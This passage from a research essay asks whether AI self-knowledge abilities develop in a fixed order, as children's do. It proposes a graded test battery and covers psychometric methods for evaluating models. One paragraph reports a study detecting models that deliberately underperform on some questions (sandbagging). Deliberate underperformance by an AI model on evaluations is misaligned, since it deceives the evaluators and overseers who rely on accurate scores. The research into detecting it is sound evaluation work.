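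A score can also stay the same while the strategy behind it changes. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn English statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. They tested the models on sentences where only the grammatical rule worked. Three-layer models scored around 70 per cent and followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they consistently followed the wrong rule. If three in ten had done so, the six-layer average would also have been around 70 per cent.

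The same could happen in an authorship test. A model might first pick the better-written text as its own and later learn to recognise its own style, without any change in accuracy. Researchers would have to look at which texts it got wrong to detect the switch.

Evidence since 2023 supports neither side completely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. It leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect changes in a model's internal mechanisms. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) argues for a real transition because several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed together. That is stronger evidence than a jump in one score, but the measures aren't independent if they all describe the same output.

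### How psychologists tested for a real transition

Developmental psychologists had faced the same question about Piaget's stages. In 1992 Han van der Maas and Peter Molenaar proposed a way to answer it, using a branch of mathematics called catastrophe theory. It describes how a gradual change in a cause can produce a sudden change in behaviour. Their model predicts several signs of a real transition, including these:

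- **Two clusters.** Scores fall into a low group and a high group.
- **An empty middle.** Few or no scores lie between the groups, because intermediate behaviour is unstable.
- **Dependence on direction.** The switch happens at a different point on the way up than on the way down. Water behaves like this when it stays liquid a few degrees below zero as it cools, although ice melts at zero.

Jansen and van der Maas (2001), in *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II*, looked for such signs in the balance-scale task, in which a child sees weights at various distances along the two arms of a scale and says which side will go down. Children first consider only the weights (Rule I) and later sometimes take distance into account (Rule II), according to Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser (2007) in *Rule transition on the balance scale task*. When the weights are equal but one is further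 out, a child who follows Rule I says the scale will balance.

To test whether a child's answers depend on the direction of change, a researcher can keep the weights equal and move one of them further out, step by step, then back again. The child may start to take distance into account only when the difference is large, but continue to do so when it is small again. Jansen and van der Maas concluded that the change from Rule I to Rule II is a genuine transition.

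Schapiro and McClelland later reproduced the same signs with a simple neural network. According to Schapiro's thesis, the network's processing varied randomly, and the network adapted to its own answers during the test. Its continuous processes accounted for nearly all the data, although a few children changed more sharply than the network did. Schapiro concluded that children's sensitivity to distance usually grows gradually.

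The signs are therefore evidence of a transition but not proof. The threshold effect that creates a false jump can also produce two clusters of scores. If a child's sensitivity to distance is just too weak to affect one answer, the child will get a whole set of similar questions wrong, while a slightly more sensitive child will get them all right.

Researchers can look for two clusters in AI models by training many copies with different random seeds and scoring them on a continuous scale, as Zhao and colleagues did. This takes dozens of training runs, so it is practical mainly for small models. Finished models from different companies are a poor substitute, since two clusters might only reflect two styles of post-training.

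It is harder to show that there is no intermediate stage, because researchers need many questions and closely spaced checkpoints. The Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of training, so a change that took 900 steps could look instantaneous.

Dependence on direction is the hardest sign to interpret. Researchers could raise the strength of a concept injection step by step during a conversation, then lower it, and record the strengths at which the model starts and stops reporting a thought. Because a model's parameters don't change during a conversation, any effect of direction would have to come from earlier in the conversation, and the model might just be repeating its last answer.

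Reversing the training itself would be more informative. In the grammar experiment, researchers could gradually increase the share of sentences that favour the correct rule, then reduce it again. If a model switched to the correct rule at one share on the way up and switched back at a clearly lower share on the way down, that would be good evidence of two stable strategies, especially if this held across seeds.

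## Designing a graded battery for AI models

Evidence of a sudden transition concerns one ability at a time. A graded battery also requires several abilities to appear in the same order across systems. Its tests must give consistent results, and failing them must reflect a lack of ability rather than unwillingness. No set of self-knowledge tests has yet met all of these conditions in children, animals or AI models.

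### How the cases compare

| Case | Order tested within individuals? | Same order across groups? | Separate tests agreed? | Failure told from unwillingness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror mark and related tests | Rarely, and at fixed ages | No; mirror and trolley tests changed places | No | In animals, with marks in direct view; seldom in children |
| Theory-of-mind scale | Yes | Mostly; some tasks changed places | Mostly, in young children | Not directly |
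| Gaze tests of false belief | In a few studies | Unknown; the main test didn't replicate | No | No |
| Questions about own beliefs and ignorance | In part | Little tested | Weakly | In part, by changing who asked |
| AI mirror benchmarks | Finished models only | No | Unclear; two models took both | No |
| AI own-message test | Finished models only | Yes, in 25 models | In part | In part, by editing activations |
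| Concept injection | Detection only, across training stages | Unknown | No; detecting and naming came apart | In part, by removing a refusal pattern |

The theory-of-mind scale comes closest, although it mainly tests what children know about other people. Most of the AI studies used only finished models.

However, researchers can study reluctance more directly in a model than in a child. Gemma reported far more injected concepts after researchers removed the internal pattern behind its refusals, but they can't suppress a child's obedience to see whether the child would then touch the mark.

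### An illustrative battery

The battery below is only an illustration, and the order of its rungs is a guess. Every question has two options, shown in both orders, and the score is the probability the model assigns to the correct one. Guessing therefore scores 50 per cent throughout, and a habit of answering "yes" doesn't help.

| Rung and model task | Nearest child test | Matched control without self-reference | Continuous score: probability given to | Chance level | Main confound |
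|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Own message:** which of two messages did you write? | Mirror mark test, loosely | Which message did speaker A write, in other people's conversation? | The message with the assistant label | 50% | Formatting of assistant messages |
| **Own knowledge:** which of two questions are you more likely to get right? | Partial-knowledge task | The same choice about another named model | The question it answers more reliably | 50% | How hard the questions look |
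| **Earlier answer:** which of two answers would you have given before reading this passage? | Own-past-belief task | What would a person who hadn't read it have answered? | The answer it gives without the passage | 50% | Mistakes that anyone could predict |
| **Own reply:** which of two words will your reply to a new prompt contain? | None | The same prediction about a near twin | The word its reply does contain | 50%, if both words are equally common | Replies that any similar model would give |
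| **Altered sentence:** which of two sentences did researchers alter in your activations? | None | Which sentence contains a word that doesn't belong? | The altered sentence | 50% | Strength and layer of the change |
| **Added concept:** which of two concepts did researchers add to your activations? | None | Which concept does this passage hint at? | The added concept | 50% | The added pattern favours its own word in any answer |

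Several rungs need further precautions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) warns that a model can improve its confidence ratings just by being less confident about questions that seem difficult, without knowing anything about itself. The own-knowledge rung should therefore pair questions that other models find equally hard. On the earlier-answer rung, researchers should get the model's answer from a separate conversation without the passage, because the model could just repeat an answer it had written in the same conversation. For the added concept, they should also ask an unrelated question with the same two options, to measure how much the pattern biases the model towards the concept's word.

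Only the own-knowledge and earlier-answer rungs have reasonably sound counterparts in children. The own-message rung resembles the mirror test only loosely. The mirror test comes first for children, but the own-message rung needn't come first for models, because they acquire language before anything like a body and need language even to attempt this rung. A rung that required a simulated body might well belong near the top. The last two rungs have no counterpart in children, who don't have activations that an experimenter can edit.

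A model might have the information but still answer wrongly because of its post-training. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoided this problem with an approach borrowed from animal research. It tested whether models could use knowledge of their internal states to their advantage, without asking them to describe those states. Leading models released since early 2024 showed increasing signs that they could use their own confidence and anticipate their own answers, though only coarsely and in some contexts. A second version of the own-knowledge rung could let the model choose which question to answer for points. If it chose well but described its knowledge badly, the problem would be with reporting.

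### Fitting a statistical model to the answers

With answers from enough models, researchers could test whether the Rasch model fits. It has fitted AI benchmarks badly so far. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 models on eight benchmarks of safety and truthfulness, and the data rejected the Rasch model on all eight. The Rasch model assumes that every question separates stronger from weaker models equally sharply. The researchers instead used a model that gives each question its own sharpness, called discrimination, as did *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025):

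P(pass) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

This matters for a ladder because, when questions have different discriminations, their order of difficulty can depend on the model's ability. Suppose question A has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 0.5, while question B has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2. A model with an ability of −1 has a 38 per cent chance of passing A and a 5 per cent chance of passing B. For a model with an ability of 2, the chances are 73 and 95 per cent. A is easier than B for the weaker model, but the order reverses for the stronger one, so no single ranking fits both.

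Estimating these values well takes many models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and picked the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one half. On one benchmark, those questions kept only 28 per cent of their discrimination in the other half. The figure rose to 68 per cent when the researchers added statistical assumptions that limit extreme estimates.

Continuous scores provide more information from a small number of models than right-or-wrong scores do. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which data from two models were enough to recover the questions' difficulties almost perfectly when each answer was scored as a probability, compared with at least 64 models when answers were scored right or wrong. Real models would give less precise results, because the simulated probabilities contained very little noise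 and followed the statistical model exactly.

Many commercial models don't reveal probabilities, which makes them hard to compare with open ones. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, combined probabilities with right-or-wrong answers and compared the two for 22 models that had both. Right-or-wrong answers tended to give higher estimates of the same model's ability, partly because a correct option earns full credit even if the model only just favours it. If researchers used probabilities for open models and right-or-wrong answers for commercial ones, the commercial models might seem to know themselves better than they do. Asking a commercial model the same question many times and using the share of correct answers would reduce this problem. But Takayama and Shimizu point out that repeated answers from one model don't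 count as answers from more models.

### Models from one family are not independent cases

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses the term "pseudoreplication" for treating one model's repeated answers as if they came from different participants. Counting related models as separate cases creates a similar problem, because models from one developer often share training data or even starting parameters. Alibaba supplied 36 of the 192 models in the safety study.

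Even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that two models both got wrong. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent for random choices. Among 71 models on another, the figures were 60 and 33 per cent. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99 per cent of the time, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

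A standard formula shows how much this can matter:

effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of models, m is the number in each family, and r is the correlation between members of a family. Sixty models in families of six, with a correlation of .5, provide about as much information as 17 independent models.

Researchers first need to know which models are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 models with the same architecture, which came from six separate training runs. Its tests, which compare the models' parameters, reliably distinguished related pairs from unrelated ones, but they only work when those parameters are available.

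Linguists have a similar problem, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) deals with it by splitting each language's features into a part shared by its whole family and a part specific to that language. The same method would suit model families, but it wouldn't account for everything, since Kim and colleagues also found shared errors across companies.

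### Questions that work differently in different families

A question works differently in two model families if models of equal ability have different chances of passing it. For instance, its chat format may be more common in one family's training data. If many questions on a rung have this problem, the battery lacks measurement invariance.

To check for this, researchers have to compare models of equal ability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) explains that this was difficult for translated benchmarks because the language itself affects how well models do overall, so there was no neutral measure of ability to match them on. In the illustrative battery, researchers could match models on the controls and the other rungs. This would reveal faults in a few questions, but it could miss a fault that affected the whole battery.

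The problem may be common. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), models completed a 44-item personality questionnaire as if they were particular people. In one condition, each pair of models differed in how 16 to 22 of the items related to the underlying traits. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers should stop giving AI human tests and develop tests for AI instead. Researchers would then not have to assume that a test measures the same thing in a model as in a person, but they would still have to check that it measures the same thing in different models.

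They would also need to check that scores correspond to behaviour. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality designed for humans. The scores were moderately consistent across different wordings, but they didn't match the models' behaviour in other tasks and were sometimes negatively related to it. For the own-knowledge rung, a useful check would be whether high-scoring models are better at asking for help with tasks they would otherwise fail.

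### Versions, seeds and fresh questions

The best data would come from open models whose developers saved checkpoints throughout training and after each stage of post-training. Testing these checkpoints would show whether a model gained an ability or only learned to express one it already had. For models without post-training, researchers would present each question as a text to complete and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two options.

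To test whether models reach one rung before another, researchers should count how many independent training runs show that order. If either order were equally likely, six runs would all agree only about 3 per cent of the time. Researchers should also repeat the analysis with several pass marks, in case the order depends on the mark chosen. Training six large models just for this would be very expensive, so researchers could use small models with many seeds for the easier rungs but would have to accept weaker evidence for the harder ones.

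Researchers also need to know whether a model has seen the test before. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) lists prior exposure among the problems that make benchmarks unreliable, because a model can score well by memorising the answers. Several of the rungs are partly protected because the correct answer depends on the model being tested. For example, a published answer key could not include which of a model's sentences a researcher is about to alter. But a model could still learn from published papers what such a test looks like and how successful models replied.

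Researchers can write fresh questions for each round and compare scores on old and new ones of equal difficulty. A model that does better on the old ones has probably learned something from seeing them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing models' answers to individual questions, which would let other researchers check the order. Researchers could do this and still have fresh questions by publishing each set after using it and keeping the next one private.

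A model can also fail on purpose. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to behave unusually cautiously on some questions, then looked for models whose passes and failures didn't match the questions' difficulty. The method caught at least 80 per cent of these runs with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, but only 35 per cent of runs in which the model was cautious on every question. It is harder to use when testing a ladder, because a model that passes hard rungs and fails easy ones might be holding back, but might also be evidence that the ladder is wrong. Discarding all such models would make the ladder look better than it is.

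### Whether the battery measures more than general ability

Larger models do better at most tasks, so they may pass harder tests in the battery without having any ability specific to self-knowledge. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten common benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in scores. Kearns argues that such a dominant factor is often just a proxy for model size, and proposes a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, which in turn influence test scores.

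The dominant factor may also reflect progress over time. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that early models were bad at everything and later ones good at everything, which makes any two tests correlate. Among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, one factor explained 92 per cent of the variation on four benchmarks. Among those from late 2024 onwards, it explained 64 per cent, but that figure comes from only four models.

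Scores on other kinds of test are harder to reduce to one factor. On the safety benchmarks, one factor explained only 47 per cent of the variation, and truthfulness was almost unrelated to how readily models refused requests. These benchmarks measure tendencies more than abilities, so a self-knowledge battery could give a different result. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) treats it as an open question whether models' knowledge of their own thinking is one general skill or several separate ones.

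To test whether the rungs measure a common ability, researchers could predict each model's score on each rung from its general ability and its score on the matched control. The difference between the actual and predicted scores would be the part specific to the self. If those differences correlated across rungs in unrelated model families, that would be good evidence for a common ability. Otherwise, the rungs would measure separate skills at best.

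Differences between scores can be very noisy, however. Suppose the self-referring questions and their controls each have a reliability of .8, meaning that 80 per cent of the variation in scores is real, and the two scores correlate at .7. The simple difference between them has a reliability of only (.8 − .7) ÷ (1 − .7), or about .33. Each rung would need hundreds of questions, because with fewer, measurement noise could hide a common ability.

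*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes adding questions about whether a model can describe its limitations without inventing abilities. Such questions would be less useful here because developers can teach a model a correct description of itself.

### Predicting larger models in advance

A stricter test is to fit the battery to smaller models, publish predictions for larger ones, and only then test them. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, developed a method that could provide the rival forecast. They reduced the scores of 77 models on standard benchmarks to three numbers per model, the first of which explained nearly 80 per cent of the variation. Within each model family, this first number rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict performance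 on a new task from the three numbers.

They fitted these curves to 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama 2 7B and tested them on 30 trained with more. The curves predicted several abilities that other researchers had called emergent, such as unscrambling words, much better than training computation alone did. Ruan and colleagues registered their predictions in May 2024 and by September had checked them on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The predictions held up well. When predicting arithmetic, the researchers left a mathematics benchmark out of the measure of general ability to avoid partly predicting arithmetic from arithmetic. For the same reason, this battery's measure of general ability should leave out tests of self-knowledge.

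For each higher rung, the two competing forecasts could use the same formula:

expected score = 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a + b × G + c × L)))

G is general ability, and L is the model's self-specific score on the lower rungs. The researchers would estimate a, b and c from the smaller models. The forecast from general ability alone sets c to zero. If including L doesn't reduce the forecast error for larger models, the lower rungs add nothing useful to the forecast.

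To show that it works, the battery should predict both the order in which the rungs appear and which of two equally capable models will do better on a higher rung. Predicting the order isn't enough on its own, because rungs that differed only in the amount of general ability they required would also appear in order.

Some evidence suggests that a model's results on easier questions can predict its results on harder ones. Truong and colleagues tested this with 6,612 checkpoints from models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They estimated each checkpoint's ability from the easier questions on a benchmark, then used that estimate to predict performance on the harder ones, usually with a small error. They also predicted results on a harder science benchmark from an easier one. On three benchmarks where nearly all questions were equally difficult, their method failed to predict which training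 data would work best for larger models. Each rung should therefore include questions of varying difficulty.

A successful forecast can be misleading if developers have trained their models on similar tests. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that such training makes performance look more predictable. Forecasts should therefore use new questions and be made separately for models before and after post-training.

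### Profiles instead of a ladder

The idea of a ladder may be wrong. In 2020 the philosopher Jonathan Birch and the psychologists Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton argued against ranking animals on a single scale of consciousness. They proposed giving each species a profile with five dimensions: the richness of its perception, the richness of its emotions, the unity of its experience at one time, its continuity over time, and selfhood. One species can rank above another on one dimension and below it on a second, so there may be no answer to which is higher overall. Their proposal concerns consciousness, but the same reasoning applies to abilities. Krakauer similarly suggests describing different forms of intelligence, animal or artificial, by their dimensions.

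A second objection is that models and children develop differently. Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, argue that children build complex abilities on simple ones, while models can acquire the complex ones without the simple ones. They cite tests in which GPT-4o came close to human performance at understanding intentions, which children manage at six or seven, but failed badly at a form of perspective-taking that children reportedly master at three. Perspective-taking also didn't improve with model size. These tests used images and videos, so some failures may have come from misreading a picture. Luo and colleagues don't think this difference is inevitable, and propose training future models on the simple abilities.

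Supporters of a ladder can point to a clear sequence inside language models. Many models learn to continue a repeated pattern by finding the last time the current word appeared and copying what came next. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that this mechanism relies on a simpler one, which keeps track of the previous word and forms first. A study of 34 models found that all those with more than one layer changed abruptly at a similar point in training, when the copying mechanism formed. The order holds because the copying mechanism uses the simpler one. Nobody has shown that any rung of the illustrative battery depends on the one below it in this way, and detecting and naming a concept seem to rely mostly on different parts of a model.

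The two views make different predictions:

| Test | If the rungs form a ladder | If models have separate profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Independent training runs | Nearly all reach the rungs in the same order | The order varies with the training data and post-training |
| Two equally capable models | The one with better scores on lower rungs does better on higher ones | Scores on lower rungs don't help to predict higher ones |
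| Extra training on one rung | The model learns the next rung faster | Only that rung improves |
| Disabling what a model uses for one rung | Higher rungs get worse, but their controls don't | Other rungs stay about the same |

The argument that models and children develop differently fits either column. Models could all follow one order that differs from children's. A ladder would then work for models, but their place on it couldn't be translated into a child's age. The results could also be mixed. For example, if own message always came before own reply but own knowledge could come at any point, researchers could keep the one dependable step and report the other scores as a profile.
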